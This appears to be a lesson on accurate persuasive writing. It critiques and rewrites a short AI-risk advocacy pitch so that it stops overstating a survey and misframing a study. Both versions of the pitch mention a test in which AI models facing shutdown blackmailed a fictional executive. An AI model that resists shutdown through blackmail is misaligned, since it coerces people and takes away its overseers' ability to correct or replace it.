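> Artificial intelligence could seriously disrupt our lives if we don't get it right. Half the experts building it say there's a one in ten chance that it ends in disaster. And it is already fighting back. When a leading AI learned that its company planned to shut it down, it blackmailed an executive 96 per cent of the time. We still have time to fix this. Write to your representative and demand safety testing.

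The first sentence understates the risk, since Nora fears much more than disruption. The claim about experts overstates the survey, because most of the people who answered it weren't building advanced AI and most of those invited didn't answer. The blackmail story leaves out that the company and the executive were invented, and "fighting back" implies a motive that the experiment didn't establish.

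This version is also 80 words long:

> I think there's a one in ten chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, perhaps human extinction. About half the researchers who answered a 2024 survey put the risk at least that high, though only a tenth of those asked replied. In a test that made them choose between failing and doing harm, many AI models blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. Companies may fix such faults themselves, but someone independent should check. I'd like you to ask your representative to require that check.

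Nora's revised pitch no longer has her most quotable number, the image of a machine fighting back, or the comforting line about having time. It also sounds more hesitant, because she points out the weakness in her own survey. But the opening is stronger, since "human extinction" is more alarming than "disrupt our lives". Listeners learn what she fears, that the estimate is hers, and that the blackmail happened in an artificial test.

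The new pitch still has some weaknesses. The survey mostly set no time limit, so its figures don't match Nora's "this century" exactly. She has no room to say that some models hardly ever resorted to blackmail. Her reply to the objection about companies is also weak, because it gives a reason to check their work but no reason to expect them to fail.

Nora could compare the two versions by giving each to a different group and asking what worst outcome the speaker fears, whether most of the researchers invited to take the survey answered it, and whether the AI in the story has blackmailed a real person. People who heard the first version would probably get most of these wrong. She could also ask both groups whether they would write to their representative. If more people in the first group said yes, she would know roughly how much persuasive effect she had lost by being accurate.

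A 15-second slot leaves room for about 40 words:

> I think there's a one-in-ten chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century, perhaps human extinction. Many researchers put it lower. Companies may prevent it themselves, but someone independent should check. I hope you'll ask your representative to require that.

Nora keeps the number and still makes clear that it is her own and that others dispute it. She also still replies briefly to one objection. She has to cut the survey and the experiment because there isn't room for either with the details that keep it from misleading people, and leaving both out is better than presenting them without those details. She can still test the wording on a few people before the broadcast, and if she says "one in five" by mistake, she can ask the programme to correct it on air.
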